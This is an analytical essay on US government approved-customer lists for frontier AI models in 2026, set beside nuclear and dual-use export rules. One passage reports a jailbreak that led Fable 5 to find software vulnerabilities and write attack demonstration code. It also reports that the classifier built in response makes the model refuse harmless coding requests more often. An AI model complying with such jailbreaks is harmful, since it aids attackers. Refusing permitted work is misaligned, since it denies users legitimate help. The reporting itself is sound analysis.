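# Government lists of approved AI customers and how they fail

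## What an approved-customer list is and what it assumes

An approved-customer list, which newspapers usually call a whitelist, names the people, companies or institutions that may receive a sensitive technology. A seller must refuse everyone else or get a government licence before serving them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports with both civilian and military uses, has kept one since 2007. Its Validated End User (VEU) programme lets named foreign companies receive specified goods at named sites without a licence for each shipment. In June 2026 the US government applied the same idea to AI models.

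An approved-customer list exempts the customers on it from a restriction, so it has an effect only while that restriction is in force. The Commerce Department had put export controls on Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. On 26 June it waived the licence requirement for more than 100 US institutions named in an annex, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Four days later Anthropic announced, in a message that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted, that the department had lifted the controls altogether. The annex then had no effect, because no institution needed a waiver any more.

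The value of a place on the list depends on how strict the rules are for companies not on it. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the chapter of the US export rules that governs the VEU programme, a company refused entry faces no new licence requirement and can still apply for licences one at a time. BIS also keeps a list of approved chip designers, and the rules for unlisted designers are stricter. Factories must presume that advanced chips from a designer without approved or authorised status fall under export controls. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

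### Terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from export control. A dual-use item is a good, a piece of software or a body of technical knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The end user is whoever finally uses it. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the US rules, excludes forwarding agents and intermediaries. If a freight company in Rotterdam signs for a crate on its way to a laboratory, the laboratory is the end user. The end use is what the laboratory does with the contents. A glossary from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock (UALR) defines it as a detailed description of how the recipient *intends* to use the goods, so an official deciding on approval reads a statement of intention.

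A company's beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, even if the public register names someone else. An affiliate is any company linked to another by ownership or control. A subsidiary and its parent are therefore affiliates, as are two subsidiaries of the same parent.

For AI, the important distinction is between a model's weights and its API. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer send requests to a model and get answers back while the model stays on the provider's computers. When BIS wrote conditions for approved foreign data centres in January 2025, it limited where their operators could store the weights of the most advanced models. It did not prohibit them from offering access through an API, and said it would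 prohibit this only if the same restriction applied to computers in the United States.

### How a new company fares

Suppose a six-week-old trading company wants to buy something sensitive. It has an address, a website and a director nobody in the industry has heard of. Whether it can make the purchase depends on which kind of rule applies.

Under a denial list, the sale can probably go ahead. A denial list names those who may not receive a technology without a licence. The best-known American one is the Entity List, which BIS first published in 1997. Listed organisations are not always cut off completely, but licence applications involving them usually face a presumption of denial, according to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016). To list an organisation, officials need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it has acted against US security or foreign policy interests or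 poses a significant risk of doing so. They have no such facts about a company that is six weeks old, so the seller will not find its name on the list. Other rules may still stop the sale, for instance if the item needs a licence for that country regardless of the buyer.

In *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS expressed concern that listed organisations were setting up new foreign companies to get round the list, and that it then had to spend time adding those companies one by one. It therefore extended the restrictions automatically to any foreign company at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS has since suspended that rule until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Even in force, the rule would help against the six-week-old company only if someone could find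 out who owned it.

Under an approved-customer list, a company that has not been listed cannot buy, even if nobody knows anything bad about it. To be added, the company must supply the evidence itself.

A case-by-case licence falls in between. The exporter describes a particular deal and names all the parties, and officials review it before deciding, so a newcomer may be approved or refused. The drawback is that businesses can't be sure any application will succeed. BIS advertised the VEU programme as a remedy, promising on its archived page *Validated End-User Program* "no uncertainty about whether a license application will be approved", because approved customers would need no individual licences. Officials make one decision about a customer instead of many about shipments, which saves everyone a lot of paperwork. But that decision is also a forecast, because it has to remain right for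 shipments that nobody has yet ordered.

Companies also choose their own customers, and from the outside this can look much the same. MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* reports that Anthropic itself decided to open an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 150 more organisations. A company can loosen such a policy whenever it likes, and a new customer's access depends on how cautious the company is, whereas with a government list the state makes the final decision. Some cases are mixed. OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers approved by the Trump administration, which O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, described as a response to a government request at a time when the official framework for vetting models was still voluntary.

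### Two ways to be wrong

A government can mistakenly approve a customer who should not have the technology or refuse one who should. A rule that reduces one mistake tends to increase the other unless someone gathers better information. So choosing between a denial list and an approved-customer list largely means choosing which mistake to risk when information is missing.

Let *p* be the probability that an applicant is hostile, *B* the benefit of serving an honest customer and *H* the harm from serving a hostile one. On average, approval does more good than harm only if (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, or equivalently, *p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

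If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 25 percent. Most companies are honest, so it makes sense to sell to an unknown company unless there is evidence against it, which is how a denial list works. If the harm is a thousand times the benefit, the threshold falls to about 0.1 percent, and an official who is 99 percent sure of an applicant should still refuse it. A clean record is then far from enough, and there is a strong case for making applicants prove themselves.

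Nobody has good figures for *H* when the technology is new, and *B* is easy to underestimate because it includes more than the seller's revenue. For example, if a hospital would have used a model to find security holes in its own network, refusing the sale leaves those holes open.

Of the two mistakes, the US government's voting rules favor restricting too much. The End-User Review Committee, with members from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, oversees both the VEU list and the Entity List. According to BIS, the committee must be unanimous to approve a VEU but needs only a majority to remove one, while it can add a name to the Entity List by majority but must be unanimous to take it off. A department that disagrees with a VEU decision can appeal to the more senior Advisory Committee on Export Policy, which decides by majority, so a single department's veto can be overruled.

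Wrongful approvals are also harder for officials to discover than wrongful refusals. An honest company that has waited months for an answer will complain to the agency and probably to its member of parliament or Congress. A hostile company that has been approved has every reason to keep quiet, so officials have to go looking for it.

### The argument in five premises

The case for an approved-customer list, as a way of keeping a technology out of the wrong hands, can be set out like this:

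1. The applicant is who it says it is.
2. The government knows the applicant's owners and affiliates.
3. The customer stays the same after approval.
4. The technology, and the use of it, stays with the customer.
5. Somebody notices breaches, and can then withdraw access.

Therefore only customers whom the government has judged acceptable get to use the technology.

Identity comes first because officials judge a company only through its file. BIS asks a VEU applicant for every name under which it does business and a full physical address, and does not accept a post office box. This catches applicants that do not exist, but it is less useful against a front company, which may have a real office and staff but buys on behalf of someone else. The premise holds only if the papers are genuine and the applicant is buying for itself, not for a party the government has not approved.

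Ownership needs a separate check, because a company can be truthful about its name and business and still take orders from a parent that nobody looked up. This differs from fraud because the orders may be lawful. BIS asks VEU applicants to describe their ownership, subsidiaries and joint ventures, along with any ties to governments or armed forces. The list also has to make clear which affiliates an approval covers. If it covers "the company" and the company has forty subsidiaries, the government may have admitted all forty without vetting them.

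The assumption that a customer stays the same matters more for a list than for a licence. A licence usually covers a particular deal, so the buyer has less time to change. An approval can last for years, during which the customer may be sold, merged or taken over by a creditor. Someone who would fail the vetting may be able to buy a company that has passed it. BIS treats what a VEU put in its application as a continuing statement of fact and requires the VEU to report any material change promptly. An approved chip designer must make a new request to the committee after a change of control. Both rules are weak because they rely on the customer to report the change, even when a hostile new owner would be reporting itself.

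The list also depends on what the customer does with the technology. The simplest failure is resale, which BIS tries to prevent by confining VEU goods to the customer's own site, or in some cases a site it effectively controls, unless the agency authorises a transfer. But a customer can keep an item on site and still let other people use it. It can rent out time on a computer, for example. It can also pass a stranger's questions through its API account and send back the answers, without anything that people would call an export item leaving the building. The premise therefore has to cover use as well as possession, because a rule about possession alone would miss much of what matters in AI.

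The last premise is that a breach can be both noticed and acted on, and a list can meet one of these conditions without the other. To notice a breach, a government needs some view of what happens after delivery. BIS, for example, inspects the records of VEUs and can visit their sites. To act on a breach, the government or the seller needs a way to cut the customer off. BIS can revoke a VEU's status, which stops the next shipment but does not recover earlier ones. An API provider can end a customer's access to the model at once by closing the account, but a customer with a copy of the weights still has a working model after losing approval.

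The conclusion needs the fifth assumption, that breaches will be noticed, only because the first four are never certain. On the day of approval, an official can examine documents about the customer's identity and ownership, but has only a promise that the customer will not change hands or share what it receives. That promise is worth something only if a customer who breaks it is likely to get caught and has something to lose.

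The argument also assumes that the government judges well. According to BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs*, the committee must determine whether an applicant is "a reliable recipient" of controlled items. It could have every fact right and still decide wrongly. Officials run the same risk with every licence they grant, whereas the five premises are about whether the customer they judged is the one who ends up using the technology.

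A hostile buyer needs to defeat only one of the five checks and can look for the weakest. Thorough identity checks do not stop someone who buys a company already on the list or finds an approved customer willing to resell. Extra effort on a check that already works well may therefore add little protection.

Even without a clever opponent, small chances of failure add up quickly. If each premise had a 95 percent chance of holding for a given customer, and the chances were independent, all five would hold only 77 percent of the time. Even if vetting were so much better that each customer had a 99 percent chance of never causing a breach, a list of 100 customers would have only about a 37 percent chance of no breach at all. These figures are only illustrations, and real failures are unlikely to be independent, since one blind spot in the vetting can let in several bad customers at once. The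 harm from a single failure depends on the technology. One bad customer on a list for machine tools may mean one missing machine, but one on a list for model weights may be enough to lose control of the model, because a copy can be copied again.

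## The US lists of approved users for frontier models in 2026

The American lists began as one company's own choice of customers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, would use a new model to look for security flaws in important software. More than 40 additional organisations that build or maintain such software also got access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that about 200 firms had access by early June, after an expansion.

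The law firm HSF Kramer mistakenly calls the April model Mythos 5. Anthropic's name for it was Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was an update of it, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and came out on 9 June. The government therefore stepped in three days after Mythos 5 came out, rather than leaving it with private customers for two months.

### An order and a letter

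On 2 June, a week before that release, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency would decide with the help of classified tests of the model's hacking ability. The developer could then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else. It could also work with the government "to select trusted partners" who would get the model early.

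The plan therefore included a modest approved-customer list from the start. Developers took part voluntarily, chose the customers jointly with officials, and needed the list only for early access. Under the order, partners are chosen to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it gives no criteria for choosing them. It also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company left off the list can't sue under it. The order states that its section on frontier models authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

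Ten days later the Commerce Department used other powers to impose a licence requirement. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. BIS had sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about exports to China, but according to HSF Kramer this was the first time it had used export controls to keep foreigners from accessing a frontier model.

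The letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sending the Mythos or Fable models anywhere in the world, or giving them to any "foreign person" wherever located. It applied until further notice, threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets BIS require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers knew of no precedent for using the second power against every foreigner in every country.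 The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although BIS had previously advised that it was not.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), another law firm's analysis. The letter did not apply to American citizens using the models inside the United States. But Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer reports that, while the controls were in force, the company changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data, presumably to comply with the directive.

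The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration. But officials told Axios that Amazon had raised the alarm and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

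### Two lists in one day

In another letter on 26 June, Lutnick said Anthropic would no longer need a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in Annex A, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls remained in place for every other organisation, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

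Commerce never explained why it freed Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, before Fable 5, but the reason may be that the two products depend on different protections. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to anyone and relies on safeguards to stop misuse, and the jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) had been found in that model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic relies mostly on choosing its customers. Vetting 100 customers could therefore address worries about Mythos 5, but not worries about a product for the general public.

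That same Friday, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers. The government had asked it to start small, and OpenAI agreed, calling this a "short-term step" in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). Commerce sent no letter and imposed no licence requirement, whereas the other company's list rested on export law. By that evening, two leading AI companies were serving their best models to short lists of customers acceptable to Washington.

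Four days later, on 30 June, Commerce withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless coding requests more often.

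Lutnick's letter of that day lists three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to bring the licence requirement back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". It set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

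Annex A was now legally irrelevant, but part of it survived in practice. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply its remaining Glasswing partners, American or foreign, but it said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to them. It had good reason to consult the government first, because its best models had just spent 18 days offline and its reprieve was conditional.

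### The trusted partner programme

In July there were signs that this habit of asking was becoming a system. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story that survives in a repost, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the White House had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, one of CNBC's sources said that Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched the same week, would put the White House in charge of approving recipients. The June order had called for such a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, but gave it no part in choosing customers.

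The White House denied the story. An official said that the administration did not approve AI releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026). This could be literally true even if a company submitted its customer list to officials and dropped the names they disliked, because the company would still make the decision. The statement is hard to reconcile with the letter of 26 June, in which a cabinet secretary attached a list of permitted recipients and kept the right to change it. But that letter was no longer in force by July, and the official may have been referring only to the voluntary arrangements.

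Officials finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August and showed it to selected companies three days later. Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that the White House had no plans to publish it. Some of the contents leaked. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day government review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This exclusion is consistent, since nobody can restrict a published model to approved customers.

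Axios could not establish who would count as a trusted partner, or whether foreign governments could qualify. The question of foreign governments soon became a practical one for Britain, whose AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that by late September the White House wanted new models from OpenAI and Anthropic to undergo a US review before the institute tested them.

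The same month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership of the trusted partner programme as perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The list of members, the entry criteria and the length of membership are not public. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

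As of December 2026, the government and companies both help decide which customers get access. The June order still offers developers a voluntary review and a joint choice of early customers. Commerce has shown that it can impose a licence requirement on one company overnight, and told Anthropic that it might do so again. Otherwise, companies vet customers themselves. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, its November 2026 version, to organisations that pass its own verification programmes, and mentions no government approval in its terms. In June, it had to wait for a list from Commerce. Officials may still have a say, because an informal consultation need not appear in a product's terms.

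### Who was on the lists

Annex A approved organisations, and the approval covered their employees. The key sentence, printed by both Semafor and Axios, exempts the "entities identified in Annex A" and "their foreign national employees". If a large American bank is on the annex, an Indian engineer at its New York office may use Mythos 5 without Commerce knowing who she is. She would lose access if she moved to a bank that isn't on the list.

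The exemption covers every foreign employee, whatever their country, and the press reports mention no check on individuals. It doesn't mention contractors, whom companies often hire for the kind of security work that Mythos 5 is good at. Affiliates are a bigger gap. A subsidiary in Ireland is normally a separate legal entity, so its staff are not employees of the American parent. Whether they could use the model depends on whether the annex lists the parent alone, the parent and its subsidiaries, or particular divisions. Semafor, Axios and Bloomberg quoted the letter, but none of them printed the annex, so outsiders cannot tell which it lists.

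Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that suitable safeguards were in place for "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described the group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Neither statement gives criteria that an applicant could try to meet. The United States has thousands of hospitals, utilities and banks that operate critical infrastructure, but the annex listed only a little over 100 institutions, some of them government agencies. Something else must have separated these institutions from the rest, and it may have been that they were already Anthropic's customers.

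The one clue about what could disqualify a customer comes from Semafor, which reported that US officials had been concerned about Mythos partners with close links to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications company. If so, the government was considering customers' connections as well as their conduct, which is the right approach if it feared front companies or hidden investors. But this report doesn't show that anybody checked who owned the hundred or so approved customers, and two weeks would have been a short time to do it.

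The passages quoted in the press contain no expiry date. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the reports describe no procedure for joining it, leaving it or appealing. Under the Validated End User programme, by contrast, four departments vet applicants under published rules, and approved companies must report material changes. Annex A, as far as outsiders can see, depended on one cabinet secretary's judgement. The quoted passages don't require a listed organisation to report a new owner, nor do they specify who would check what it did with the model. It's possible that the full letter or the contracts with Anthropic covered these points. The annex mattered for only four days, so it didn't have time to fail in any of these ways.

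Accounts differ on who decided which customers were on the GPT-5.6 list. OpenAI wrote only that its partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it notified the government. O'Brien reported that the administration approved the customers. Park reports in *The Federal Gate* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The memo is the strongest evidence of the three, because Altman was explaining to his own employees why they could not sell the product more widely and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role. OpenAI did not name the customers, say whether an approved company could share access with its subsidiaries, or explain what would get a customer refused.

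### The dispute over discretion

The government's case is about security and speed. Commerce cited the risk that the models would help foreign military intelligence, and its spokesman Benno Kass told Semafor that it had needed "just two weeks" to safeguard security while keeping America's lead in AI. Mayer Brown's lawyers have many doubts about the legal basis, but they accept that the models' reported hacking abilities give the security concern a factual basis. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A practical argument for acting by letter is that writing a regulation takes months, while a model on general release can reach millions of people in days.

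Many security specialists thought the action of 12 June was a mistake. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed it had a factual basis.

Much of this disagreement is about what to count as harm. In the earlier calculation, the case for refusing an unknown customer grows with *H*, the harm from serving a hostile one. *H* should include only the harm the model adds, since a hostile customer who cannot get Fable 5 will use something else. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon technique added almost no harm, and cutting off honest users would be justified only if an extremely high share of users were hostile.

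Officials could reply that one successful jailbreak makes others more likely, and that the next might unlock much more. Anthropic partly concedes this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, written on the evening of the shutdown, which says that somebody will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities. The argument is serious, but it applies to every powerful model that relies on safeguards, and Commerce's letter covered only two models from one company. Anthropic made the same point when it warned that applying the standard to everyone would halt all new releases.

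Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard. OpenAI objected more broadly. In its announcement accepting the GPT-5.6 list, it said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. Both companies lose money when they cannot sell their models, which is a reason to discount their views somewhat, although the point about network defenders does not depend on who makes it.

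Nobody outside the government can say how many users were wrongly excluded. About 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June, and a little over 100 institutions regained access on 26 June, which suggests perhaps half were left out. The share could be higher or lower, because the annex included government agencies that may not have been among the 200. All the foreign partners were missing, since Semafor describes everyone on the annex as a US institution. Some American partners were missing too, since Anthropic said on 30 June that it still had domestic partners to restore. European officials complained to Semafor about their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

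Critics also say that a voluntary system has become compulsory in practice. Spencer Fane's lawyers argue that once a government has used a letter and the threat of prosecution to take a product offline, its later requests are no longer really voluntary. HSF Kramer makes much the same argument. Commerce did not formally break the June order, because the disclaimer about licensing covers only what the section on frontier models authorises, and another clause leaves every department's existing legal powers intact. But a developer deciding whether to refuse a "voluntary" review will look at what happened to Anthropic, and that legal distinction is unlikely to reassure it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected to the GPT-5.6 list on similar grounds, saying that appointees in Washington were deciding "who's in and who's out" with no law, process or oversight.

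In May, before these events, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" in AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). But an early-access list picks winners, if only for a few weeks. A bank that can scan its systems with a new model a month before its competitors has an advantage over them, and so does a security company that can tell clients it has the model. Officials might have good reasons for every name on the list but be unable to show it because the reasons are secret.

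The framework's secrecy also favours some developers. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy entrenches the largest AI companies, which had seen the rules, while smaller and open-source developers had mostly been kept out of the briefings (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026).

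For open-source developers the disadvantage is probably small at present, because the framework exempts open models. It is more serious for a small company whose closed model is nearing the frontier. OpenAI can plan a launch around a 30-day review and have the right security and logging in place beforehand, but a smaller rival may learn of these requirements only when officials tell it that its model qualifies. There are reasons to keep part of the system secret, since the tests of hacking ability are classified and a published customer list would help attackers choose which companies to target for access to the model. But the White House could publish the entry criteria, the length of an approval and a way to appeal without revealing any customer names or test questions.

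A court might have forced the disclosure of some of this. Anthropic was in the best position to sue but chose to negotiate, which HSF Kramer's lawyers think may have been the faster way to get its models back. The challenge came instead from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that had used Fable 5 in its business until its Canadian teams lost access. In *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, it asked a court to strike down the directive of 12 June, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Annex A could not have helped Legion even if it had listed the company, because it covered only Mythos 5.

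The outcome of the suit is unclear. Commerce lifted the controls within days of the first reports of the case, which left a judge with little to strike down, although Legion could argue that the controls are still a threat because the government openly reserves the right to reimpose them. Lawyers at Spencer Fane note that Commerce gave Anthropic's business customers no notice when it imposed the controls or when it lifted them. They suggest contracts that specify what happens if a government order makes a model unavailable and that require the supplier to show it could switch to a substitute.

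## What nuclear and dual-use export rules approve

Annex A was a list of organisations. Under older export rules, governments also approve countries, single sites, particular machines and purposes, and most rules combine several of these. The choice matters because officials examine what they approve and take much of the rest on trust. An official who approves a country may know nothing about the company that receives the goods. One who approves a company at a particular address has probably looked at it closely, but needs a way to find out if the goods later move to another address.

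### Promises between governments

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a club of countries that export nuclear goods, published its first guidelines in 1978. It added a second part, for dual-use items, in 1992, according to its *What are the NSG Guidelines?*. The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains. In the United States, the Energy Department handles nuclear technology and assistance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles equipment and material, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items, according to the commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

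Part 1 of the guidelines covers items made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fissile material and equipment for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Exporters call these items the trigger list. The name comes from a 1974 list of items whose export triggered safeguards (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2016). Safeguards are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A supplier could sell equipment on the 1974 list only if the nuclear material passing through it would come under safeguards.

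Under Part 1, a supplier should approve a sale only after the buyer's government has formally assured it that the transfer is for peaceful purposes. The assurances also cover later transfers, for which the new recipient's government should give the same assurances. For the most dangerous items, including heavy water, weapons-usable material and enrichment technology, the importing government must also promise not to pass them to a third government without the original supplier's consent, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/539/Revision 9*.

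The July 2011 version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, *INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1*, sets further conditions for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The importing country must follow the guidelines itself and have told the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls. It must also sign an agreement with the supplier that provides for safeguards "in perpetuity", and accept agreed standards for guarding the material and international standards for nuclear safety.

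All of these conditions are about the state. That makes sense for a power reactor, which takes years to build, is hard to hide and usually belongs to a utility that its government knows well. A government is also likely to outlast any company, so its promise means more when there is no end date. But a government can only keep a promise about companies if it can police them, which is presumably why the 2011 version includes a condition on export controls. If a small contractor in the buyer's country copies the drawings for a pump and sends them abroad, the government may never find out, even if it gave its assurance in good faith.

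Safeguards have a different gap, because a country can have some facilities under inspection and others outside it. Under an arrangement that the NSG accepted in 2008, India puts a list of civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards and foreign suppliers may sell to those, while its weapons programme stays outside. Inspectors can check that imported uranium remains in the listed reactors. But the more fuel India imports for them, the more of its own uranium it can spare for unlisted facilities, and an inspector at a listed site would see nothing wrong. A list of sites controls where the supplied item goes, but does much less to control what the item frees the buyer to do elsewhere.

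Part 2 deals with items such as precision machine tools, which both centrifuge workshops and car factories need. Too many companies buy these items for governments to negotiate over each purchase, so the supplier gets information from the buyer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* call for a statement from the end user that specifies the uses and locations, and an assurance that nobody will use the item in work on nuclear explosives or in fuel-cycle activities outside safeguards. If the buyer's country does not follow the guidelines, the supplier should also obtain a promise that the item will not go to a third country without the supplier's consent.

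The Part 2 assurances extend to "any replica" of what the supplier sold. If a factory buys one machine and builds three more like it, the promise covers all four. The drafters had seen that technology can spread by copying as well as by resale. But the promise is hard to check, because the supplier knows only about the machine it shipped.

When one NSG member refuses an export, it also tells the others so that they can refuse if the buyer tries them next. This practice, called the no-undercut policy, does not help against a buyer whom no member has yet refused.

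### A list of countries

Some nuclear assistance needs no decision about the buyer. The US rules are in 10 CFR Part 810, which applies, for example, to American engineers who want to help with a reactor abroad. According to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile, the energy secretary can authorise such help with the State Department's agreement, after consulting the Commerce and Defense Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The secretary has authorised help to many destinations in advance, and an American company whose activity is "generally authorised" in this way needs no other permission under Part 810.

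The January 2025 appendix of approved destinations, in FindLaw's *10 CFR Pt. 810, App. A—Generally Authorized Destinations*, includes Germany and Japan, but also Egypt, Kazakhstan, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and the IAEA. India is not listed, although it has had access to the nuclear market since 2008. When the Department of Energy revised the regulation in 2015, it kept India, China and Russia among the destinations that need specific authorisation, so officials still review each proposal.

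A country list is cheap to run, and an exporter can check it in a minute. It is also the least precise kind of approval, because the government judges the country and not the customer. A national utility in Vietnam has the same status as a contractor founded there six weeks ago. The main protection is that the list does not cover every activity. Part 810 separately identifies activities that need specific authorisation, and the Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* provides for reports and for revoking an authorisation.

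Some entries also limit what is approved within a country. Mexico's covers only activities related to certain published IAEA documents, and Ukraine's refers the exporter to special conditions. The department can therefore approve particular arrangements in a country it only partly trusts and decide on the rest individually. This creates more paperwork, and an exporter can no longer tell from the country's name alone whether a project qualifies.

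### Named companies at named addresses

The Validated End User programme is far more specific. The authorisation that BIS now calls a General VEU authorisation is available only in China and India. The rules are in section 748.15 of the export regulations and several supplements.

An application can come from the customer or from a company that wants to sell to it. The government can also nominate a customer, which is free to decline. The applicant must give details of its identity and ownership and list each item it wants, with the item's control number, technical parameters and intended use. It must also give the address where it will use the items, say whether it plans to send any of them abroad, and explain how its record-keeping will meet the rules. Someone with authority to bind the company then signs a letter accepting the conditions and agreeing to on-site reviews by US officials.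 No applicant can get approval for certain items, including those that BIS controls because of their use in missiles.

The End-User Review Committee considers whether the applicant has worked exclusively on appropriate end uses, how well it has complied with US export rules, and its ability to prevent misuse and diversion. It also considers the applicant's technology plans, its relationships with other companies, how good the host country's export controls are, and whether someone should visit the site before approval. BIS says the committee may consider other information as well. BIS gives no weights or pass mark for these factors, so applicants can't tell how well they must do on each one.

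The committee has 30 days to decide once all its agencies have the complete application, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant to answer questions. If it approves, BIS publishes the company's name and its eligible items and addresses in a supplement to the regulations.

On 17 May 2026 that supplement listed five companies. Four were in China: Advanced Micro Devices China, Applied Materials (China), Boeing Tianjin Composites and Lam Research Service. The fifth was GE India. The entries are detailed. Boeing Tianjin Composites may receive certain machine tools at one address in Tianjin, but only tools with accuracies no better than 13 microns. Applied Materials can have chipmaking equipment sent to its depots, while its Shanghai headquarters may receive only technology, meaning technical know-how. VEUs in China may use the items only for civilian purposes, while those in India may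 also use them for military purposes. In both countries, BIS bars certain activities that it lists elsewhere, such as work on nuclear weapons.

The addresses are not always the customer's own. Lam's entry includes 15 warehouses in China, most of them on logistics companies' premises, because the rules let a VEU use sites it effectively controls. This makes sense for spare parts, which a repair company needs to keep near its customers, but the people who handle the goods every day may work for a company that the committee did not approve.

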